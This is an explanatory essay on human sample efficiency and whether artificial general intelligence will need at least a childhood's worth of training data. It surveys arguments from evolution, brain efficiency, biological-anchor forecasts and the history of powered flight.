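# Human sample efficiency and the data that artificial general intelligence will need

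## What sample efficiency means and how the argument runs

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are sample-efficient. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, and a child learns to talk from the speech of a few households. Machines with comparable skills train on more driving or text than anyone could take in over a lifetime. One explanation is that evolution shaped the human brain to learn quickly. Some people infer from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the range of intellectual work that people can, will need at least as much data as a human childhood provides. A bolder conclusion from the same starting point is that AGI must match the brain in computing power.

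### The terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. A chess program meets neither definition, but a system that could do an accountant's job this year and learn a patent lawyer's the next would be a fair candidate. The well-educated adult is a convenient standard here because such an adult is the product of a childhood's worth of data, meaning all the experience a person takes in between birth and adulthood.

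If one learner passes a driving test after 30 hours and another after 3,000, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient on that test. The ratio could be quite different on another test. The software engineer Steve Newman, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), suspects that the term is a crude label for a mix of separate abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence itself as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its priors, its experience and how far it has to generalise. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises this definition.

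A prior is the built-in structure, earlier knowledge and expectations that a learner brings to a task before seeing the task's data. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal learns the word at once, because the child can already tell animals apart. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), the essay that gives this example, argues that sample efficiency is poorly defined until someone specifies the prior. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances, which comes to about 93,000 hours at sixteen waking hours a day. Whether the teenager needed 30 hours of experience or about 93,000 depends on whether those earlier years are counted.

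Machines can have priors too. A network that starts from random settings has almost none. Developers of language models start with such a network and pretrain it, a long first phase of training on a very large and general body of data. If they later train the same model on medical scans, for example, what it learned in pretraining serves as its prior for the scans.

Developers count text in tokens. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, explains that these include words, punctuation marks and parts of words, so "unteachable" might count as three: "un", "teach" and "able". A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and people often compare it to a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. A standard approximation ties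 the three together:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens give about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a separate quantity that measures the rate of computation. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 55 years to complete this training run, so developers spread the work across many chips.

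### Evolution as a search over learners

Learning changes one brain within one lifetime, while evolution changes the genes from which later brains grow and so can change how those brains learn. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) draws a loose parallel between evolution and machine learning, in which the genes are the adjustable parameters and the individual's fitness is the quantity that evolution maximises.

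Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, makes the parallel more exact by way of meta-learning, or learning to learn. A meta-learning system has an inner loop, in which a learner practises a particular task, and an outer loop, which adjusts the learner so that practice works better. In one popular algorithm the outer loop searches for the initial weights θ of a neural network that minimise

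L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ is the network's error on task t, φₜ is the set of weights after one step of learning on that task, and α sets the size of that step. The formula measures the error after the step, so a good θ is one that gives low error after a little practice, even if it performs badly before any practice. Griffiths likens the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime.

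Griffiths adds that this kind of tuning makes sense only if the amount of data in the inner loop is fixed. A developer with a larger budget can usually collect more data for a machine, but a person's supply is fixed, because a human life contains less than a million hours of experience. People also have to learn some things much faster than that, because those who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived.

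When animals that adapt quickly leave more offspring, the genes behind quick adaptation spread, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) cites a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan as a compelling demonstration that evolution can select for faster learning. Two loops are a simplification, though, because people also learn how to learn during their lives, for example at school. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes three nested loops, with evolution outermost and each loop supplying structure and priors to the one inside it.

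It is still unclear what evolution, the outer loop, passed on to humans. Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining on a larger data set, which suggests that humans inherit something like stored knowledge. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* favours an inherited ability to learn, at least for language, partly because genes do not vary with the language a family speaks.

### The strong form and the weak form

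The strong form of the argument concerns computation:

1. Natural selection improved brains over a very long time, under tight limits on energy, size and speed.
2. The human brain is now close to the best possible design, so no system can do the same intellectual work with much less computation.
3. AGI does the same intellectual work.
4. Therefore AGI will need at least about as much computation as a human brain.

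Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives detailed support for the claim that the brain is near a limit. Cannell splits efficiency into separate measures, including energy, space, speed, circuits and data, and estimates that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy for its size. The brain runs on about 10 watts, while a graphics chip of similar throughput uses about 300. If brains turn out to be extremely efficient overall, Cannell expects AGI to use computation and data in brain-like ways, and even to need something like an upbringing.

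The energy estimates aren't enough to establish the strong form's conclusion. They concern how much energy the brain uses per operation, while the argument depends on how many operations the work takes. Cannell says that efficiency at the level of circuits is far harder to measure. "As much computation as a brain" is also ambiguous. It could mean the rate at which a finished AGI computes or the total computation used to train it. Forecasters who mean the total, and count what one brain computes from birth to adulthood, call their estimate the lifetime anchor.

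Someone can reject the strong form and still hold the weak one. The brain may be far from optimal overall. By Cannell's figures, its signals are about a million times slower than a computer chip's. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, points out that a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal, neither of which need stop an engineer from building a larger network. Data was also a tight constraint, perhaps tighter than brain size, because a longer childhood gives predators more time to kill an animal. Newman infers from the driving example that learning from few samples is one of the things evolution optimised people for. Newman also notes that crude machines easily outdo people at jobs evolution did not prepare people for, such as multiplying large numbers or moving piles of dirt, and that it is much harder to build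 machines that outdo people at the jobs it did prepare them for.

That gives the weak form:

1. People reach adult competence on one childhood's worth of data.
2. Natural selection pressed hard on the amount of data that human learners need, whatever it neglected elsewhere.
3. Engineers will not beat the result of that selection, at least not by the time they build the first AGI.
4. AGI has to acquire from data roughly the competence that people acquire in childhood.
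5. Therefore the first AGI will need no less than a childhood's worth of data.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that engineers will not beat evolution at sample efficiency. Selection optimised the brain to learn within the limits of a skull and 10 watts of power, and a better learner may be possible without those limits. A machine that used a power station's output to process each example might learn more from it. The weak form also doesn't settle how much computation training will need, because training FLOP depends on the number of parameters as well as the number of tokens.

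### What "needs a childhood's worth of data" can mean

The conclusion can be read in at least three ways, and people switch between them. In what follows, C is the amount of data a person receives in childhood, and D is the amount that goes into the first AGI.

On the minimum reading, D will be at least C and may be any amount more. On the best-guess reading, C is the middle of the forecast, so D is about as likely to fall below C as above it. On the sufficiency reading, it is possible to build a learner that would become an AGI on C alone. The evidence for this is the child. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum describes the child as the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence. But the child starts with an evolved prior, which engineers would have to get from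 somewhere. And if extra data is cheap, developers may reach AGI by using far more than C, without ever finding a learner that needs only C.

Suppose developers train on a hundred times C and still have no AGI. That result is consistent with the minimum reading, but it shows that C was too low as a best guess. On the sufficiency reading, developers need a better algorithm or a better prior, and buying more data may be a mistake. Now suppose a laboratory builds AGI on a tenth of C. The minimum reading is then false and the best guess was too high, but the sufficiency reading still holds.

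The weak form supports only the minimum reading. Under its premises, engineers will not do better than the evolved learner but may do worse. A machine without the human prior might need many times C, which is consistent with the minimum reading but hard to reconcile with the other two.

So the weak form alone is a poor reason to expect AGI late. Developers passed the minimum long ago if data is measured in words. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that leading models use close to a million times the data a person hears and reads while growing up. The minimum looks harder to meet if the data must come from experience in a body. *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, a web page that lists claims of this type, includes the suggestion that a machine may also need a 20-year childhood with 15 hours a day in the physical world, or 109,500 hours in total.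 That need not take 20 years, because machines can pool what they learn. A thousand robots would log the same number of hours in under five days, although machines may learn less from hours gathered in parallel than from hours that build on one another.

People who agree that something fundamental is missing from current algorithms can still make different forecasts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* contrasts two such forecasts. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, guesses that human-level AGI will run on one consumer gaming chip, and that training it from scratch will take no more than that. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap that AGI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. They disagree about how hard the missing piece will be to find, and a figure for C doesn't help settle that.

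### Where the argument can fail

Kokotajlo proposes two tests for anyone who cites a feature of the brain as a reason to think that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) is far off. They must show that the feature is probably necessary, and that engineers will not work it out fairly soon after they have networks of sufficient size and training time. For sample efficiency, those tests and the weak form's own premises come down to five disputes:

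- How large the gap is. The answer changes with the unit (words, hours, sensory input) and with whether the count includes what the learner already knew.
- What evolution supplied. It may have been knowledge, the wiring of the brain, or the rules and goals of learning. Patel favours the last of these, on the ground that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model.
- Whether engineers can supply the same thing by design, by automated search, or by pretraining on other data.
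- Whether size can replace data. Larger networks learn more from each example, and by Patel's figures the brain has about 100 trillion synapses against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Patel doubts that closing this difference would be enough.
- Whether AGI needs human sample efficiency at all. A company can train a model very wastefully, once, and spread the cost over billions of uses, which nobody can do with a human apprentice. That works best for common tasks, and less well for jobs that keep throwing up problems unlike anything in the training data.

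## The case that AGI will need at least a childhood's data

Defenders of the weak form have to show that natural selection strongly favored people who could learn from less data, and that engineers have no quick way to match the result. They have better evidence for the first point than for the second.

### Why experience was expensive

An animal needs time to gather data, and it can die while gathering it. Griffiths describes three limits on that time. The tightest is survival, which is why a gazelle can run shortly after birth. The second is the trade-off between exploring (trying things to find out about them) and exploiting (using what one already knows). Exploring is most useful early in life, when the learner has many chances left to use what it finds, and how long it stays worthwhile depends on how long the animal lives. The third limit is the lifespan.

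People also cannot copy what one brain has learned into another, so most of what a person knows is lost when they die. Teaching and language preserve some of it, but each child still has to start learning from the beginning.

Kokotajlo points out that evolution was already running through millions of individuals over millions of generations, so testing small changes to the brain's design required almost nothing extra. Since a longer childhood led to more deaths, Kokotajlo expects selection to have built in instincts and shortcuts wherever they could substitute for experience.

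All this is a good reason to expect people to learn efficiently, but a weaker reason to think they are near any limit, because an animal only has to do better than its rivals for selection to favour it. Engineers are under less pressure to limit how much data they use because, as Griffiths notes, getting more is often easier than designing a good prior.

### Cannell's separate measures of efficiency

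To show that the brain is near the physical limit on energy efficiency, Cannell multiplies the least energy that physics allows for a reliable switching operation by the number of synapses in the brain, their firing rates and the length of the brain's wiring.

The evidence on circuits is less direct. People can recognise what they see in about 0.1 to 1 second. Nerve cells are slow, so this allows only about a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, and Cannell infers that the brain uses close to the fewest steps possible. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early layers that resemble the brain's first visual area. Cannell takes this as a sign that both have found an efficient solution, although two processes can reach the same good solution without it being close to the best.

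For data, Cannell mostly compares people with the machines of 2021 and earlier:

- In image recognition, the best networks matched trained people with about 100 labelled examples per category. People had the benefit of perhaps a billion unlabelled images, at one a second for 32 years.
- In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But it evaluated far more imagined positions for each move than a person can, so it learned less from each one.
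- In language, Cannell expected models of the GPT type to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person.

Cannell concludes that nothing in this evidence suggests the brain learns inefficiently. This is a weaker result than Cannell's result for energy, which compared the brain with a physical limit. AI systems lagged behind people in 2021, but that doesn't show that no system could do better than people.

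Data has a theoretical limit too, so someone can reject Cannell's claims about energy and circuits but accept the one about data. Cannell describes an idealised learner that holds many candidate models of the world and discards about half with each bit of observation. Starting from N equally likely candidates, it needs about log₂ N bits to find the right one, which is 20 bits for a million candidates. Even if an engineer could do the brain's work with a hundredth of the energy or operations, the learner would still need 20 bits. The brain may even use so much computation because data was scarce, processing each observation many times to learn more from it.

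The claim about data is vulnerable because the limit given by the same formula depends on the prior. A learner that starts with a thousand candidates needs only 10 bits, so people are hard to beat only if engineers cannot supply a prior as good as theirs.

The strong form also doesn't have to mean that AGI is far away. Cannell estimates that if researchers understood the rest of how the brain works, they could train a brain-sized model in about a month on roughly 1,000 graphics chips, for about a million dollars.

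### The improved argument

Kokotajlo thinks most appeals to the brain's efficiency are worthless as forecasts, but sketches one version that might work. It takes its inspiration from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long report on how much computation transformative AI (TAI) would take. The steps are:

1. Transformative AI will do work such as managing companies, leading armies and designing chips. Call centres and lorry driving offer plenty of training data, but automating them would not transform the economy.
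2. A slow learner fails at the harder work. By the time it has enough experience, its skills are out of date or it has made a lot of expensive mistakes.
3. So transformative AI probably has to be about as data-efficient as people.
4. Researchers have tried for decades to build such a learner without success.
5. Larger networks learn more from each example, but on the existing trend even networks hundreds or thousands of times larger would fall short of people.
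6. Spending the extra computation on an automated search for better learners probably won't work either, since evolution needed large populations over many generations.
7. Nothing suggests that a learner must be as big as a human brain to be efficient. If small networks still learn poorly after decades of work, a further decade with big ones is unlikely to fix that.
8. Transformative AI is therefore probably decades away.

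Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not yet convinced by it. Kokotajlo had not checked its claims, which seemed plausible enough to be persuasive if true, and thought some of them looked false. Kokotajlo also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that powered flight was far off.

The argument's third step is about how fast the finished system learns on the job, whereas the weak form is about how much data goes into building it. The two differ greatly in Cotra's version. Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. Cotra notes that this method had not become much more sample-efficient in decades, and doubts that anyone will write a learning algorithm by hand that comes close to human sample efficiency. Developers would instead have to use the slow method to train a model that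 has its own, faster way of learning. This is the two-loop arrangement of meta-learning, and the outer loop needs a great deal of data.

Cotra's example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Suppose it takes an hour of play to tell whether a small change has made the model a better learner. Cotra estimates the number of such trials as

trials ≈ 1,700 × P⁰·⁸

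where P is the number of parameters. For a model with 3 billion parameters, which Cotra places between a bee's brain and a mouse's, this gives about 65 billion hours of play. A person is awake for roughly 105,000 hours before turning 18, so the model would need over 600,000 childhoods' worth of experience to become a quick learner of games. For the learning abilities that evolution shaped, Cotra's starting assumption is worse: each trial might last months or years, like an animal generation.

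If that is right, the first AGI will need vastly more than a childhood's worth of data. Cotra also lists ways to avoid this. Developers can train a model to imitate people, or have people reward behaviour that will have good results later, and some skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Cotra's best guess was that such methods would shorten the trials to hours or days.

The claim that no quick gain is coming has held up less well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed about 30%. Over five years, the higher rate compounds to a factor of about 240 and the lower one to about 4. These rates describe savings in computation, so they don't show that data requirements fell as fast, but they make it risky to forecast from the inefficiency of one year's algorithms. Cotra had acknowledged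 doing very little research on this part of the model.

### Human-made devices and natural ones

Cotra has a separate reason, from the history of engineering, to expect the first transformative AI to be less efficient than a brain. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, briefly investigated how human technologies compare with their natural counterparts. According to Cotra's summary, the human versions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

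Cotra treats the brain's rate of computation as something like the energy a device uses to run, and the computation a brain does while growing up as more like what it takes to manufacture the device, because growing up is how an adult brain gets made. Partly for this reason, Cotra moves the lifetime anchor up about a thousandfold, a choice Cotra calls somewhat arbitrary. The anchor still gets only 5% of the weight in the final forecast, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* disputes that low weight. Cotra objects partly that the anchor clashes with the size and training needs of current deep networks, but a machine that learned more as the brain does might not have those needs.

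There is a similar gap in data, but AI systems may have been trained on far more data than they needed. By Cotra's figures, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, its Dota-playing system on 200 lifetimes of play, and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar on 10,000. Developers had little reason to economise on data that was cheap, such as simulated games of StarCraft.

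Human devices sometimes outperform evolved ones. Solar panels convert sunlight a little more efficiently than leaves do, although a plant repays the energy spent on building it much sooner. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes gathering more cases to find out how efficient engineers' designs are when they first match evolution's performance, and how long engineers then take to double or triple it. The weak form concerns the first AGI, so it would be strengthened if first versions were usually inefficient. If engineers usually overtook evolution quickly, the childhood minimum might not hold for long.

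### The puzzle of the long human childhood

Evolution did not minimise the number of years people spend taking in data, as we might expect if selection had strongly favoured learning from little of it. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) describes the demands of a long childhood. Young chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but children in foraging societies are not self-sufficient until at least 15. Fossils suggest that even Neanderthals grew up faster than modern humans. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, against about 20% for an adult's. Human mothers also have babies at shorter intervals than their closest primate relatives, so families support several dependent children at once, with help from fathers, grandmothers and others.

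Gopnik argues that the benefits of those years outweighed the drawbacks. Because adults look after them, children are free to explore widely, and they can use what they have learned once they grow up. Gopnik (2019), in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that begins with large random jumps and gradually narrows down to avoid getting stuck on the first decent solution. Other species show a similar pattern. Cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning develop more slowly and have fewer young, while chickens hatch with a narrow set of skills ready for use and mature quickly. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* gives conventions as an example of what children learn by exploring. These differ from group to group, so genes could hardly supply them in advance.

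This reading supports the weak form. Selection would lengthen childhood until another year of learning added less to reproductive success than the burdens of food, care and danger took away. Any inherited shortcut that saved a year would have been valuable, yet about fifteen years of experience remained worthwhile. That suggests evolution could not replace this data with a better prior. However, the length of childhood depends on those burdens, and the same competence might have been possible with less data.

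Gopnik's account is harder to reconcile with the idea that evolution equipped people to learn a lot from each observation. Young children are noisy, impulsive and unfocused, and they search broadly, spending time on possibilities that turn out to be useless. Gopnik argues that this helps when the environment is varied and unpredictable. An AGI built for a known range of office work might be able to skip much of that search.

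The length of childhood may also have little to do with data. Gopnik allows that a larger brain might take longer to grow, or that selection favoured a longer life or childhood for some other reason and the larger brain followed. Energy could also matter, since a child whose brain uses most of the resting calories has less energy left for growing. In any of these cases, a childhood's data is just whatever arrived while the child was growing, and much of it may have been redundant. Gopnik thinks the changes were too fast and too burdensome to be a side effect. The burden suggests that they brought people some valuable benefit, but that benefit may not have been data.

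Kaplan, Henrich, Sterelny and others whom Gopnik cites connect the long childhood to culture, because hunting, foraging and social skills take years to pass on. On this view children do need the data, but learning takes them years partly because an adult has to demonstrate each skill and the child has to practise it. Once one machine has learned a skill, developers can copy it to other machines in minutes. An AGI might therefore need most of what a culture teaches its children, but far less than fifteen years of experience to learn it.

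## The case that engineers can do without evolution's search

Natural selection tested brain designs on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Critics of the weak form accept this, but doubt that engineers must match the result or repeat the search to build AGI. They most often cite powered flight as a precedent.

### The parallel with flight

Kokotajlo sets out the argument as two debates between two forecasters, Shorty and Longs. In the first, Shorty reasons that a brain is a giant neural network, so engineers should be able to build AGI within a few years of being able to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. In the second, set in the late 1800s, Shorty reasons that a bird is a winged creature that paddles through the air, so engineers should be able to fly within a few years of building motors that match bird muscle in power per kilogram.

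Longs makes much the same argument about artificial networks as about flying machines. Artificial networks leave out much of the brain, such as the supporting cells around the neurons, and flying machines lack feathers and don't respond to the small eddies of air that birds feel and react to. Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data, just as nobody in the 1800s knew how buzzards crossed the sky without flapping. Longs concludes that since evolution took billions of generations to produce people and birds, engineers should expect a long search of their own.

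Shorty would have been right about flight. Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines was what mattered, then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. The ratio climbed over time, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle. Kokotajlo thinks the usual story, that the Wright brothers were first because they studied birds and ran wind-tunnel experiments, explains who invented the aeroplane but not why it was invented in that decade.

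The data are rough. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were, and the bird figure comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the conclusion. Hindsight is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo made the guess before seeing the engine figures, but more than a century after the Wrights flew. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose among engine power, wing shape, light materials and steering without knowing which would delay flight the longest. And because engines were improving steadily, the first flight was bound to fall close to some milestone that a later writer could pick out.

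With AI, the choice of milestone already determines whether engineers have reached it. Kokotajlo names size and training time as the key variables, but doesn't argue for them or define either term precisely. Cotra's middle estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B took more computation than that to train, yet it has fewer than one parameter for every 10,000 synapses in the brain. So engineers have passed the milestone if it is measured by total computation, but even the leading models still fall short if it is measured by size.

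### Efficient animals and wasteful machines

The first aeroplanes had engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle, but they used far more energy than birds. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. It measures how far a given amount of energy carries each kilogram, and also how far it carries the whole animal or machine. These are its middle figures for five of them:

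| | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Per kilogram, the Wright Flyer used about fifty times as much energy as an albatross to cover the same distance. An albatross that inefficient would starve, but the Wrights could buy more fuel. Engineers therefore didn't have to match birds' energy efficiency before they could build a flying machine.

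Whether engineers have caught up since then depends on the measure and the machines compared. An earlier version of the AI Impacts comparison found the albatross two to eight times as efficient per kilogram as the best machine, a Boeing 747. Adding the Zephyr in 2022 put engineers ahead by a factor of about fifty. If weight is ignored, the butterfly still flies about 200 times as far as the Zephyr on the same energy, mostly because it weighs so little. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve, since nearly every entry had other demands to meet, such as carrying a person.

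Engineers sometimes adopt nature's more efficient features after their machines already work. Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring tomorrow's aircraft wings* (2019) describes a small remote-controlled test aircraft with hinged wing-tips that flap freely in flight. Its designers took the idea from the albatross more than a century after the first aircraft flew.

Flight may be a favourable case because engineers succeeded at it, and a list of working machines leaves out the problems they gave up on. A dialysis machine probably uses several hundred times as much energy as a kidney, which is acceptable beside a hospital bed but not inside a body. AI Impacts proposed a wider comparison of about thirty problems, including jumping, pumping blood and storing energy, which would show whether flight is typical.

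The history of flight also partly supports the weak form. The first aeroplanes used more energy than birds do, and by analogy the first AGI would use more data than a child does, as the minimum reading predicts. But the same history counts against the further inference that AGI must be far off because machines learn inefficiently.

### Why an efficient brain proves little

Kokotajlo asks what the brain would look like if AGI were easy, so that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. Evolution would still have produced the compact, intricate brain that people have, because large brains and long childhoods were dangerous and small improvements were very easy to test. Evolved organs also tend to baffle people even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, for example, some people who watched buzzards glide thought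 the birds drew a mysterious "upness" from the air.

Kokotajlo also argues that a simple learner with no instincts might have been very capable and still have left few children, because nothing would have made it want any. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct people towards food, mates and safety rather than to make them clever. Engineers would not need to copy that part to build a clever machine.

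The reasoning can be written as a calculation of odds. Let B be the observation that the brain is complex and efficient, and let "easy" mean that a simple design would be enough for AGI. Then

P(easy | B) / P(hard | B) = [P(B | easy) / P(B | hard)] × [P(easy) / P(hard)]

If evolution would have produced such a brain in either case, the first bracket is close to 1 and B barely changes the odds. Researchers' long failure to match human sample efficiency does change them, because that failure is more likely if the problem is hard. Kokotajlo's improved version of the data argument relies on this evidence.

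That is why Kokotajlo tests any argument from a feature of the brain by asking whether AGI needs the feature and whether engineers will remain unable to reproduce it. In 1895, an argument from birds' energy efficiency would have failed the first test, because aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency. An argument from birds' ability to steer and stay stable would have failed the second, because although aeroplanes did need control, engineers worked out how to provide it.

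Kokotajlo expects engineers to acquire missing features fairly quickly because they can search more efficiently than evolution did, borrow ideas from biology, and make the problem easier by adding more of whatever they have plenty of. A powerful engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly, but a much wider range of designs will fly with powerful engines. Kokotajlo's example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but a low centre of gravity doesn't steady that kind of craft. Kokotajlo later admitted the error and took it as a reason to worry more about insights that people don't know they are missing.

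### The waste in natural selection

Evolution's long search is less daunting if most of it had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, begin by estimating what it would take to repeat the whole search on a computer. They estimate that insects and all other animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, and allow a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. To fit the billion years into one year of computing, an engineer would need

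10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they expected that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

An engineer could skip much of this work. Much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution can't use the effects of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. Greater intelligence often didn't help an animal reproduce, because brains use energy and take time to mature, and an animal in a dangerous place may die before it benefits from what it has learned. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using tests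 of gradually increasing difficulty in a simple simulated world. The engineer also wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry of cells, since computers run on electricity.

Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much all this would save. It might be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and closing the gap might take a factor of as much as 10³⁰. They doubt that the savings would make a rerun of evolution practical, so the case for AGI has to rest mainly on engineers finding a different route.

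One such route is to train machines on what people have already learned, using the books and recordings that human culture has produced. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain that makes two updates a second will make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution revises the genes once. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

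### How lucky evolution may have been

Shulman and Bostrom warn that evolution could have produced human intelligence even if doing so was extremely hard. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard it is to produce intelligence must live on one of those planets, so they would find that their ancestors had evolved it however unlikely that was. This is called an observation selection effect. If evolution did need so much luck, an engineer who reran it on a single simulated planet would almost certainly not get intelligence.

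How much to discount the evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. In this example, the assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence, and some people object to it for that reason. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some set of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that set comes from a planet where intelligence appeared, so its appearance on Earth is no evidence of how easily it evolves, and people have to look for evidence in the details of Earth's history.

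One such detail is that octopuses have good memories and use tools, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. The same is true of crows and elephants, whose lines also split from the human one long ago. A selection effect guarantees intelligence only among our own ancestors, so its appearance elsewhere suggests that complex learning is not very hard to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. Simple nervous systems may still have evolved by luck, and evolution and engineers may be unable to extend octopus learning to a human level.

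The timing of human evolution is also informative. In a model that Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson developed, a step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t rises roughly as tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

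(t / T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have a little over a billion habitable years left. If evolving human intelligence took n hard steps, and all of them happened while the planet was habitable, the chance of their finishing as early as they did is about 0.8ⁿ. That is roughly 0.2 for seven steps, which is unremarkable, but less than one in a billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Whatever made people better learners than chimpanzees therefore probably didn't take a long run of improbable accidents, though it may still be difficult for engineers to work out.

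### Writing the learning algorithm directly

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against the idea that developers will run an automated search that does most of the design work and produces a finished AGI nobody understands, much as evolution produced the brain. Byrnes instead compares the genome to source code, a lifetime's learning to a training run, and an adult to a trained model, with programmers taking the place of evolution.

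The history of engineering offers some support. People who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics and experimented, but they did not breed machines over many generations. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms by hand.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for anyone to write. One example is a program that recognises lorries in photographs, which can process thousands of pictures a second and has to handle lorries of every shape and colour. Learning algorithms are poor candidates because running one can occupy a large computer cluster for weeks, and the principles behind it are fairly simple, for example that something seen once will probably turn up again.

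Slow tests also limit what a search can discover. If testing how well each candidate learns about the world takes weeks or months, years of searching will yield only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings but not to design an unfamiliar kind of learner from scratch. Programmers would learn more by examining each result and working out what went wrong.

If Byrnes is right, developers can avoid the largest data requirement in Cotra's report. In Cotra's example, training a quick learner of video games requires more than 600,000 childhoods' worth of play because an outer search has to discover how to learn. Programmers who wrote the learning algorithm themselves would need only the data for the inner loop.

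*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, also by Byrnes, assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's deep networks, that people can understand this algorithm, and that researchers will eventually find it. A machine that ran a similar algorithm on similar data should then end up about as capable as a person, so a childhood's worth of data would be about enough, as the sufficiency reading says. Byrnes suspects that even less would do, because the most able 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and even they have not spent every minute learning efficiently.

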